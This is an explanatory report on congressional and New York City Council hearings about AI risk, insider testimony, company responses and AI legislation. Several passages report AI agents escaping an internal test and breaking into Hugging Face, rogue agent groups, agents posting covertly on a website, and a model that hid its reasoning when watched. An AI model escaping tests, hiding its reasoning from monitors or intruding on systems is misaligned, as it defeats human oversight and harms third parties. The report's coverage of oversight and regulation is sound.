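Kokotajlo also said that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and he put the chance that it will do the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the staff to explain what was going on. Hobbhahn thought fully automated AI researchers were possible within two years. His *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development,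 up from under 1 per cent in February. Growth that fast makes Kokotajlo's estimate look reasonable, although the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was much more openness about incidents. He said OpenAI had had several groups of rogue agents, and that METR had been free to investigate only one, with six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. Painter, whose organisation carried out the investigation, was on the same panel and could have corrected him.

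His second proposal was to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their compute on AI research and development, and suggested a limit of, for example, 10 per cent. He thought this would slow the race and leave more compute for safety research and customers. Like OpenAI's 20 per cent promise, such a limit would need a very careful definition, because a company could evade it by relabelling research projects, which is far easier than hiding a data centre.

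### Ten hours at City Hall

The New York hearing was a City Council proceeding with no connection to the Senate. The council can pass city laws but not federal ones. Speaker Julie Menin convened all 51 members on 5 October for the first such session since 2022 (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). It lasted just over ten hours and heard 106 speakers (BetaNYC, *NYC Council hearing transcripts*). The Senate had heard from AI insiders two years earlier, so the city overstated the hearing's novelty when it described it as the first of its kind in the nation and the world (CBS News, 2026, *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*).

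A week before the hearing, the New York City Council announced that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would testify in public and under oath. Unlike in the 2024 hearing, the companies and their former staff would both answer questions. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the council had called Altman and other company heads. The companies sent less senior people, mostly from their policy teams.

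### Coxon and the code people no longer check

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 8 September, saying the companies were gambling with human lives. Less than a month later, he testified voluntarily and in person. No witness at the 2024 hearing had such recent knowledge.

*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) is the fullest news account of the session. Coxon said that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself. He said AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore".

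He could see this firsthand, at least on his own team, and a researcher still in the industry supports his account. Kokotajlo had read senators part of a published statement by Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable. Selsam wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations. This admission doesn't help his standing with his employer or colleagues, which makes it more believable.

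The risk of leaving code unread depends on what else catches mistakes. Programmers have always relied on code they haven't read, and automated tests find many faults. But a model with aims of its own could write a flaw that the tests were not designed to find, and human review is one of the few checks that don't depend on another AI. Coxon's testimony is good evidence that this check has weakened, though he did not describe a case in which a model had taken advantage of that.

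His prediction got most of the headlines. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" and that this "could end in human extinction".

### Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

Turner testified that Google had agreed to supply the Pentagon under a deal "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Before Google signed, he sent 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, "who never finished evaluating it", Turner said. Google signed while they still had the document. Turner left in June and told the council that he had felt ashamed of Hassabis and of working at Google.

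He knows first-hand what he wrote and whom he sent it to, but he knows less directly what Dafoe and Larter did with it or how much influence either had over the deal. Google could settle the order of events by producing the emails and the signing date.

Even if every detail is right, the account can be read in two ways. One is that a large company cannot be expected to delay a government contract because one researcher drafted alternative terms. The other is that Hassabis evidently thought the terms deserved a review, yet the company signed without waiting for the result. Mitchell had complained that technology companies left their ethics staff out of discussions. Turner's proposal did reach the laboratory's leadership and policy staff, but he could not see that it made any difference.

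He also put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", though his experience trying to rewrite a contract gave him no special insight into that probability.

### What the companies said

Menin asked each company's representative to quantify the worst-case risk from AI, and none of the four did. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes the longest answer, from OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer. Dwyer said they did not know the figure and did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* reports that Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not have a precise framework in front of him for quantifying the risk, which Menin found "troubling at best".

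Menin was right that companies building something dangerous should have studied the danger, but she would have learned little from a percentage. There is no agreed way to calculate one, and a company would have a strong incentive to choose a small number.

Dwyer also said that OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. This standard is stricter than anything in Altman's 2023 testimony because it applies before training rather than before release. OpenAI's agents had got out of a test only three months before Dwyer spoke. In Izaguirre's account, Dwyer doesn't say who would judge whether the case was strong enough. In 2024, Toner had asked the same question about testing.

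Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities in the company's models, said Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a role. The companies' representatives said their systems were already improving people's lives. Google's witness was Alice Friend, a policy director, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

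### The council's bills

The council was considering ten AI bills. Some would make companies disclose more about their tools, require outside approval of AI systems used in the city, or let people sue. Others dealt with deceptive deepfakes and the effect of algorithms on jobs.

Under one bill, whistleblowers who report an AI company could receive part of the fine if the company had broken the law. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes it as a trial of the country's first such scheme for AI. The payment would help with the financial cost of speaking out. But legal dangers carry no fine, so an employee who reported a rushed but lawful test would get nothing.

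The approval requirement drew the most direct criticism. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) argues that a city permit for every AI tool sold in New York would hurt startups most. That seems likely, since a large developer can spread the cost of approval over millions of customers. The bill's permit requirement also would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, where the insiders' evidence was strongest, because those agents were part of a test inside OpenAI and were not on sale.

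EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asked the council to address the harms AI was already causing New Yorkers. Mitchell and Harris had made a similar argument in the Senate.

The ten bills do not appear to have come to a vote by early December. On 12 November the council passed a ban on surveillance pricing, the practice of using personal data to decide what to charge someone (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). Menin also sponsored that bill, but it has little to do with what Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner described.

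### What had changed since 2024

Coxon said that companies "move fast, break things, fix them later". Saunders had made the same complaint about OpenAI, saying that it put speed ahead of rigour. Both thought that the people who wanted more caution were losing the argument inside their companies.

Other complaints had changed. In 2024 the witnesses mostly discussed what a company should do before it releases a model. By 2026 the concern had shifted to what models do inside the company while staff are still building and testing them, and whether anyone is watching. Saunders had warned that a future system might hide its misbehaviour until a company deployed it. OpenAI's agents did hide their misbehaviour, but during a test, which was earlier in the process than he had expected. The companies' use of AI to write their own code was also a largely new subject, as was Turner's objection to a military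 contract.

The probabilities look as if they had risen steeply, but the witnesses were estimating different things:

| Witness | Year | What might happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | 2024 | Something that could be catastrophically dangerous, within about three years | At least 10 per cent |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI does the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 | About 50 per cent |
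| Turner | 2026 | AI takeover | Roughly one in three |
| Coxon | 2026 | Humanity loses control, on the current path | More than 50 per cent |

Saunders's figure was for a system that *could* cause a catastrophe, while Turner's and Coxon's were for the catastrophe itself, so theirs would be much more pessimistic than his even if the numbers were the same. The estimates also come from people who left their companies in alarm. Researchers who think the risk is small tend to stay, and nobody called them to testify as private individuals in either year.

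### What a subpoena changes

The council issued subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) to Kokotajlo and Turner, but Coxon did not need one. Kokotajlo and Turner both testified remotely.

A subpoena can make a large difference to a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If he testifies voluntarily, his former employer can say that he chose to break his contract, but under subpoena he can answer that the law required him to testify. American courts are generally unwilling to let a private contract stop someone from answering a lawful subpoena, and many confidentiality agreements make an exception for legally compelled testimony. Willing witnesses sometimes ask for a "friendly" subpoena for this reason. It protects them only for the questions they are asked, so it doesn't cover an interview after the hearing. It also would not have allowed Turner to reveal anything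 classified about the Pentagon deal.

There is little sign that the New York subpoenas produced new information. Kokotajlo had told the Senate most of what he said there five days earlier, and had thanked senators for the opportunity. Turner had already published his account of the contract in a July essay. A subpoena would have helped Toner more in 2024, when confidentiality limited her answers, and it could matter a great deal to someone in Wynn-Williams's position.

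Menin invited current and former employees to come forward on the record or confidentially, and said that whistleblowers deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard". A confidential tip could tell the council which people and documents to subpoena, which is more useful than compelling testimony from someone who has already written an essay.

Companies can resist a subpoena, though. After the other four companies had agreed to appear, the council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Stan (2026) in *'These firms owe it to the public'*. SpaceXAI responded but sent nobody to the hearing, and Menin said she planned to go to court.

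## How did the developers answer the testimony?

OpenAI answered the complaints that Saunders and Toner made in September 2024 with a safety committee and voluntary outside testing. Both measures address things the two had criticised, but neither lets the public check whether launches became safer. Executives and lobbyists across the industry argued instead that new laws would come too soon, slow American companies down and help China. They could be right about legislation even if everything the witnesses said about the companies was true.

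Saunders told senators, "OpenAI will say that they're improving," but he doubted that the company would be ready in time. No developer sat on the panel to answer him. A news report of the hearing, TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, includes no reply from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

Three of those companies sent senior executives to the Senate the next day. Hendrix names the three executives as Kent Walker of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta. Walker was the lawyer who had announced Google's "green lane" for AI products. But the Senate Intelligence Committee had called them to discuss foreign threats to that year's elections, according to the official record, *Open Hearing* (2024).

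### A committee that can delay a launch

OpenAI's most relevant answer was its announcement on 16 September 2024, the day before the insiders testified, that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board.

The board had already formed the committee in May, the month Leike resigned, to make recommendations on safety and security. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to OpenAI (2024), so he helped recommend how closely the company should check his own launches. That summer OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, cited the committee in a letter to senators who had questioned the company's safety record, NDTV reported.

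Under the September changes, Altman left the committee. So did the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and several of the company's experts, according to TIME. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety and had joined the board a month earlier. The other members were Paul Nakasone, the retired general; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo had kept his seat.

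OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the committee's role. The committee receives briefings from company leaders on the safety tests for each major release and reports on how models behave after release. It approves a framework that is meant to include "clearly defined success criteria for model launches". Along with the full board, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with a safety concern.

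Saunders told senators the next day that OpenAI picked a launch date first and then decided how much safety work to do. On paper, this body answers that complaint, because it can approve the criteria for a launch and move the date. But the phrase "along with the full board" leaves it unclear whether the four members can stop a launch if the other directors disagree.

The committee also relies on what managers tell it. Toner alleged that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes, and a committee of directors could be misled in the same way. OpenAI did promise the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, which would help if a researcher were willing to contradict an executive in front of the board.

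OpenAI said in the announcement that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, the model Saunders discussed at the hearing, but did not say whether the committee had asked for any changes. In written questions after a hearing in May 2025, Senator Schatz asked Altman whether making sure models are thoroughly tested was one of the board's core responsibilities. Altman did not answer yes or no, but replied that the committee "exercises oversight over major model releases".

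The break-in at Hugging Face was a much harder test of OpenAI's independent committee than o1. Blumenthal (2026), the senator who had chaired the insiders' hearing, wrote to Altman on 9 September 2026, two years after OpenAI created the committee. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the board or the company had rejected any of its recommendations.

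His letter also described the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which the committee should have examined closely. OpenAI had released the model six days earlier, while disclosing that it was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. The committee may have studied that evidence and had good reasons to approve the launch, but outsiders cannot tell whether it acted as a check without knowing when it received the test results and what it advised. Later that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Whoever made that decision, it is the kind the committee exists to make possible.

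In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI also said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", which means limiting the company information each employee can access, and hiring more people to monitor its systems around the clock. Segmentation is a sensible remedy for the access flaws Saunders described the next day, but OpenAI gave no deadline and didn't say in the announcement whether such flaws had ever existed.

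### Letting the government test models

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each reached an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that studies how to test AI. Senator Padilla told the September panel that the two companies had agreed to share their models with the institute's researchers before and after release. Saunders asked for third-party testing at the same two points. He also wanted the law to require this testing and wanted the testers to share their results, which went further than the companies' voluntary agreements.

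Padilla asked Toner and Mitchell what would make the arrangement succeed. Toner had not seen the details but was pleased with the idea, and said it would depend on when testers got access and which parts of a system they could examine. A tester who receives a model two days before launch, or who can only type questions into a finished chatbot, will miss things that a tester with more time and deeper access would find.

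Toner also expected much of the testing to happen in private, which she thought reasonable. Because the public could not judge it, she said, Congress should keep asking the institute whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed. Low government salaries were only part of the staffing problem. She knew talented people who wanted to work for the government but found its hiring process impossible, and others who had been hired and given very old computers.

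Mitchell was more interested in checking what companies say about their products. She told Padilla that large companies have an incentive to report that a system works well without saying for whom or at what task, and that independent researchers could measure how it does in particular situations. She worried only that somebody might pose as a researcher to misuse a model, as she believed someone had done with Facebook.

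The Hugging Face investigation in 2026 showed why these were good criteria. Under a different arrangement, OpenAI gave information to two private groups, METR and Redwood Research. Citing *The New York Times*, Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Even a thorough investigator could miss most of what happened with only one week of records. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been using the site for weeks.

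A company that lets outsiders in voluntarily can decide how much they see. OpenAI deserves credit for letting anyone in, and it has since given deeper access to the assessors it admitted in November. But the witnesses had complained that too much depended on the companies' own choices, and a voluntary agreement did not change that.

### Altman's second appearance

Altman next testified to the Senate on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by attacking European regulation and saying that many in the AI industry had "foolishly" supported similar ideas. The other witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft and the chief executives of the chip designer AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. Nobody on the panel had left a developer over safety.

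Two years earlier, Altman had told senators that regulation of AI was "essential". He had suggested that the government consider licences or registration for developing and releasing the most capable models, under safety standards that a broad range of experts would help write and regularly update.

In 2025 Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

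Altman was answering a question from Cruz about heavy-handed government approval, but some accounts made his answer sound more sweeping. A summary in Tech Policy Press says that he called proposals requiring developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous". The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, then asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its systems. Altman did not say that companies should skip tests. He told the same committee that there "need to be some guardrails", and he agreed with Senator Klobuchar that rules should depend on how risky a use of AI is.

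Altman had still changed his position. In 2023 he had suggested that a well-designed licence to release a model, which is a form of prior approval, might work. He did not repeat this to Cruz, and instead explained his answer by citing limits on training data, obstacles to building data centres and chip factories, and rules that keep companies from making products people want. None of these is a reason to think that checking a dangerous model before release would be disastrous.

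The White House applied a mild version of that check the following year, when its review delayed GPT-5.6. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that September. One short review under a friendly administration can't show what a permanent licensing agency would do, but it suggests that government approval need not be disastrous for the company.

Altman had also changed his position on technical standards. Senator Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He later said he was nervous about "standards being set too early", and that a government body could adopt them once the industry had worked out what they should be. In 2023 he had wanted a range of outside experts involved from the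 start.

Altman's written answers contain another change. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the commitments it had made to the White House in 2023, under President Biden. Altman replied only that developing and using AI in a "safe, secure, and transparent" way was still a priority for the company. But when Schatz asked about a separate set of promises from a 2024 summit in Seoul, Altman said the company "remains committed to fulfilling" them. He may have been avoiding praise for a Biden policy while Trump was president. Even so, his answer left it unclear whether the White House commitments still applied, eight months after Hawley had welcomed the insiders' hearing as a chance to start testing the executives' promises.

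Altman agreed with the insiders about how fast AI was moving. He wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI while Trump was in office, or by January 2029. He defined AGI loosely, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", which is an easier target than the definition in OpenAI's charter that Saunders used. But his date was not far from Saunders's "as little as three years", and it makes it harder to accept the claim that standards would come too early, because if AGI is less than four years away, Congress has little time to wait for the industry to agree on them.

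### Is it too early to regulate?

Toner told senators that companies often say the science of AI safety is too young for regulation. In her restatement of the argument, developers admit that they can't yet tell when their systems will be smarter than people or make sure that the systems won't cause massive harm, but promise to be careful anyway while under "unrelenting market pressure."

A better argument for the companies is that a law has to say what a developer must do, and nobody has settled which tests predict that a model will be dangerous. OpenAI introduced a four-level risk scale in December 2023 and dropped two of the levels 16 months later. If Congress had written the first version into law, companies might still be filling in scores that OpenAI had abandoned. Mitchell similarly warned the subcommittee that a law forbidding developers to infer a person's gender might sound protective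 but could prevent them from checking whether a system discriminates against women.

She proposed that the law set goals and leave the methods to developers. She pointed out that people once thought mathematical guarantees of privacy were impossible, until researchers had privacy as a goal and found ways to provide them. Saunders suggested that developers should have to test for dangerous capabilities and face further requirements only when a model shows them. Most products would never reach that point. He said companies were already adopting similar voluntary policies, so a company that follows its own policy would have little reason to fear a law requiring the same thing.

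The argument about timing is a good objection to rules that require particular tests or scores. It is much weaker against most of what the witnesses wanted, because Congress can protect whistleblowers, fund research into measurement or make companies disclose their test results without first knowing which test is best.

### Innovation and China

Blumenthal asked all four witnesses whether regulation would hold back innovation. Toner conceded that badly designed rules can do so "quite a lot", but said other rules do the opposite. She cited a change that made banks pay for credit card fraud, after which they invented better card security. Saunders argued that a disaster would do far more damage than regulation would, as Chernobyl had done to nuclear power.

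These examples show that regulation can encourage invention, but both witnesses chose cases that suited them. Cruz did the same in 2025 when he blamed European regulation for Europe's economy falling behind America's. He said the two were almost the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50 per cent larger. But he also credited America's lead partly to shale oil and gas, which have nothing to do with how Europe regulates the internet.

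Toner also said that AI companies were losing customers because people did not trust the technology. She cited surveys in which people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI. This argument has become much less convincing. Eight months later, Altman said that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and they did so with no federal law to reassure them. Trust may matter more to a hospital or a foreign government. Smith wrote to the Commerce Committee that other countries would use American AI "only if they can trust it".

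Hawley raised China himself, saying that witnesses who warned of losing the race to China usually wanted Congress to do little or nothing. Toner called that warning "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said that China regulates its own AI companies quite heavily, and that they were struggling to keep up while facing economic problems and American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

By May 2025 the executives were describing a closer race. Altman said American models were the best in the world but led by "not a huge amount of time", and Lisa Su of AMD said China was "certainly catching up" because there are many ways to build good systems without the best chips. Executives have an interest in making the race sound close, since that helps them argue for fewer rules and more electricity. But if they were right, American companies could lose their lead during a long approval process,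 and Toner's description of China would no longer be a sufficient answer.

Her more lasting point was that rules which don't slow companies down can't affect the race. A developer loses no ground to China by letting an employee speak to a regulator. Stronger security would even help, because it would make models harder for a rival to steal. Mandatory tests before release are the difficult case because they can take time, and their supporters should admit that. The companies rarely said how many weeks a test would add or how long a delay the country could accept.

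### "Shall" and "may"

Harris told senators to judge companies by what their lobbyists do to bills. While working on AI legislation in California, he had seen lobbyists arrive at legislators' doors "at the 11th hour" and ask them to replace "shall" with "may". If a bill says that a developer "may", rather than "shall", test a model, a court can't punish a developer that doesn't, and the bill only permits what was already legal.

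Some of the lobbyists worked for individual companies and others for industry groups, which made it harder to see who wanted the change. Harris said groups proposing a bold bill would hear that it had no chance unless they weakened it, sometimes over many rounds. He also warned senators to expect requests to exempt openly released models, as companies had sought in Europe.

He described this from his own experience, but he didn't name a company or a bill or show senators an altered draft. Legislative drafts are usually easy to compare, so he could have given a stronger account. A lobbyist may also have a good reason to object to a particular "shall", such as when it requires a test that doesn't exist.

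Harris compared the lobbying with statements he had collected from chief executives. The executives quoted in his appendix differed considerably in how much they committed to. Google's Sundar Pichai said AI was "too important not to regulate", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella wanted global standards, but neither named a rule in the passages Harris chose. IBM's Arvind Krishna supported regulation as long as it was "light touch". Cohere's Aidan Gomez was more specific, saying people should have a right to know whether a machine had written what they read.

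Dario Amodei of Anthropic conceded the most. He wrote in 2023 that rigorous safety standards might lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. His statement deserves more weight than the others because the slowdown he described would also hold back his own company.

Harris said the lobbyists seemed to oppose bills that their bosses had asked for, and joked that they might be automated and running old software. A more likely explanation is that executives risk nothing by supporting regulation in general, while a particular bill has deadlines and penalties. Blumenthal summed up the companies' position as support for regulation, "just not that regulation". A company can honestly support regulation and oppose a bad bill, but it should be able to say which bill it would accept.

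OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on California's SB 1047 in the weeks before the hearing. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue those whose models caused severe harm. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, with Kwon arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic had asked for changes, some of which made the bill less strict. After legislators accepted many of them, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

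Anthropic's conduct fits its public statements better than OpenAI's does. Anthropic bargained for a milder law, which Harris might have disliked, but then said it could accept the result. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was reasonable, since a company would rather follow one law than fifty. But nine months later, Altman told federal legislators he didn't think the country needed NIST to set standards.

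California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 12 days after the insiders testified. Cruz nevertheless told the 2025 hearing that the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated".

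## What did legislators do with the testimony?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main safeguards that the September 2024 witnesses wanted for AI developers. California, New York and Illinois had enacted several of them, including requirements to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors. The hearing probably had little influence. Blumenthal and Hawley had published their own proposals a year before it, and sponsors of the leading federal bill in 2026 cited a recent incident in arguing that Congress should act.

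### The framework the senators already had

The two senators' 2023 outline, from Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent leniency towards companies they hoped to join.

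The outline would also let people sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect AI. Developers would have to disclose information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. They would also have to watermark deepfakes and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate models. A public database would record serious incidents. Other parts deal with exports to China and other rivals, the right to have a person review an AI's decision, and limits on generative AI involving children.

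Harris was the framework's strongest supporter on the panel. He would have recommended licensing, liability and labelling of AI-made content "even if I had not read it", according to Hendrix's transcript. Saunders called the independent oversight body and the transparency requirements important steps. Toner proposed six "building blocks" in her opening statement: transparency rules, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability. Her list overlaps with the framework but leaves out licensing. Mitchell mainly wanted research funding and mandatory documentation.

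John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was more sceptical, asking, "What good is licensing going to do?" Harris compared AI to law and medicine, where people who break their profession's code can lose the right to practise. Pressed on what the code should contain, he said AI systems should not harm people, discriminate or give them incorrect advice that hurts them. No general-purpose chatbot could guarantee that, so the hard part of a regulator's job would be deciding how much failure to tolerate. Kennedy also asked why existing injury and contract law wasn't enough. Toner replied that several companies may contribute to one AI product and that it is unclear which of them should pay. She added that the nearest precedent, liability for insecure software, had not worked well.

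Blumenthal told his colleagues that he would not hold them to supporting a bill they had not seen, but hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly". CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner works, had already noted news reports in 2023 that the framework would become a bill, but no bill containing all of it appears to have followed. Blumenthal lost the chair of the subcommittee when Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. In September 2025, he and Hawley introduced a much narrower bill on testing the most powerful models.

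### Seven proposals and their fate

Lawmakers took up most of the witnesses' proposals in two federal bills and three state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a federal testing programme. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would make large developers publish safety plans and submit to outside checks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties on companies.

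| Proposal | Who made it in September 2024 | Measure that took it up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of developers | Harris | Risk Evaluation Act, which only asks officials to recommend a scheme; the FRONTIER Act licenses auditors instead | No licensing law; neither bill has passed |
| Independent oversight body | Saunders, Harris | FRONTIER Act (a Commerce Department official); RAISE Act (a state office) | Federal bill not passed; New York's law takes effect in January 2027 |
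| Third-party testing | Saunders; Toner, who asked for audits | Risk Evaluation Act, FRONTIER Act, SB 315 | Illinois audits begin in 2028; federal bills not passed |
| Transparency duties | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315, FRONTIER Act | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| Liability | Harris, Toner | AI LEAD Act (2025); Hawley's 2026 bill on AI agents | Neither appears to have become law |
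| Labelling of AI-made content | Harris, Mitchell | Klobuchar's election bills; California's AI Transparency Act | Federal bills not passed; California has a law |
| Government expertise | Toner, Harris, Mitchell | June 2026 House draft that would write the federal AI testing centre into law | The centre exists, but no statute guarantees its future |

Labelling has the most complicated history. On the day Harris testified, California's governor signed the two election deepfake bills that Harris had helped draft, but a federal judge struck both down in August 2025. Two days after the hearing, the governor signed the AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers to put hidden markers in AI-made images, video and audio. These markers are close to the "hard to remove provenance data" Harris had requested.

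At the hearing, Klobuchar complained that her two election bills had cleared a committee but that Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, had "an issue with them". One would ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates, and the other would require labels on political adverts. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the ban as back at the first stage of the process in June 2026.

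Congress has been much more willing to act on sexual deepfakes, which the 2023 framework had also proposed to ban. The Take It Down Act, which Klobuchar wrote with Ted Cruz, became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. A Durbin bill that would let victims sue the people who make or share such images passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe's tracker. These bills protect victims whom voters can recognise and mostly burden the people who make or share the images, whereas a law on testing models would burden a few very rich companies to prevent something that may never happen.

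The proposal on liability has moved more slowly. Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue over a defective AI system much as they can over a defective car. Hawley announced a later bill, on reckless design and use of AI agents, the day before Kokotajlo testified.

Durbin asked the witnesses how government could regulate an industry it did not understand. Mitchell thought it could hire the right people but said technology companies were offering "million dollar packages". She suggested that government staff might work inside a company under a confidentiality agreement and "lift the hood". Harris recalled the failed 2013 launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance website, and asked for a lot more money for the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A Commerce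 Secretary can reorganise the centre again unless a statute protects it.

### A federal test that no model has to pass

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for the largest AI systems, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

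The department would look for signs that a system might escape control, help a foreign enemy build weapons, threaten critical infrastructure or deceive the people running it. Testers at least as skilled as a sophisticated attacker would try to break the system's safeguards. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks.

But the bill requires only that developers participate, not that their models do well, so a company could receive an alarming report, comply with every request for information and release the model anyway. The 2023 framework would have let a regulator refuse a licence. The 2025 bill would give the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which might include licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

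This design makes sense if the main problem is that nobody can measure these risks well, as Toner had told senators. Several years of compulsory testing by people with full access would help, and would also give the government the information it needs to act in an emergency under other laws. The design does less to address the problem Saunders described, in which a company knows about a concern but has already promised customers a launch date. Saunders also wanted companies to share test results, but this programme would be largely classified.

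The bill's ban on releasing an untested system applies only when a developer gives outsiders access. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal test, although OpenAI might already have been required to give the department information about the model.

FedScoop reported that the bill was introduced as Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, had spent a hearing that May attacking the idea of government approval for AI. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no progress after that referral. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

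### The vote to let states keep their AI laws

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025, before most of the relevant laws existed. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. Cruz wrote a Senate version under which states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband grants. Blackburn, who had attended the insiders' hearing, negotiated a five-year compromise with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

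Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, because several senators who voted to remove it had supported it until the compromise fell apart. The vote still mattered a great deal for what the witnesses had asked for, because California enacted SB 53 less than three months later and a moratorium would probably have made it unenforceable.

Blackburn was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy, an important issue in Tennessee. She had raised the same concerns at the 2024 hearing, where she told the witnesses that Congress needed a national privacy law "before we start down the AI path". Toner and Harris agreed with her that Americans had too little protection, but she already held that view before they testified.

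Efforts to override state laws soon resumed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In a 2026 framework, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would still have let states enforce general laws against fraud and protect children.

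### The FRONTIER Act

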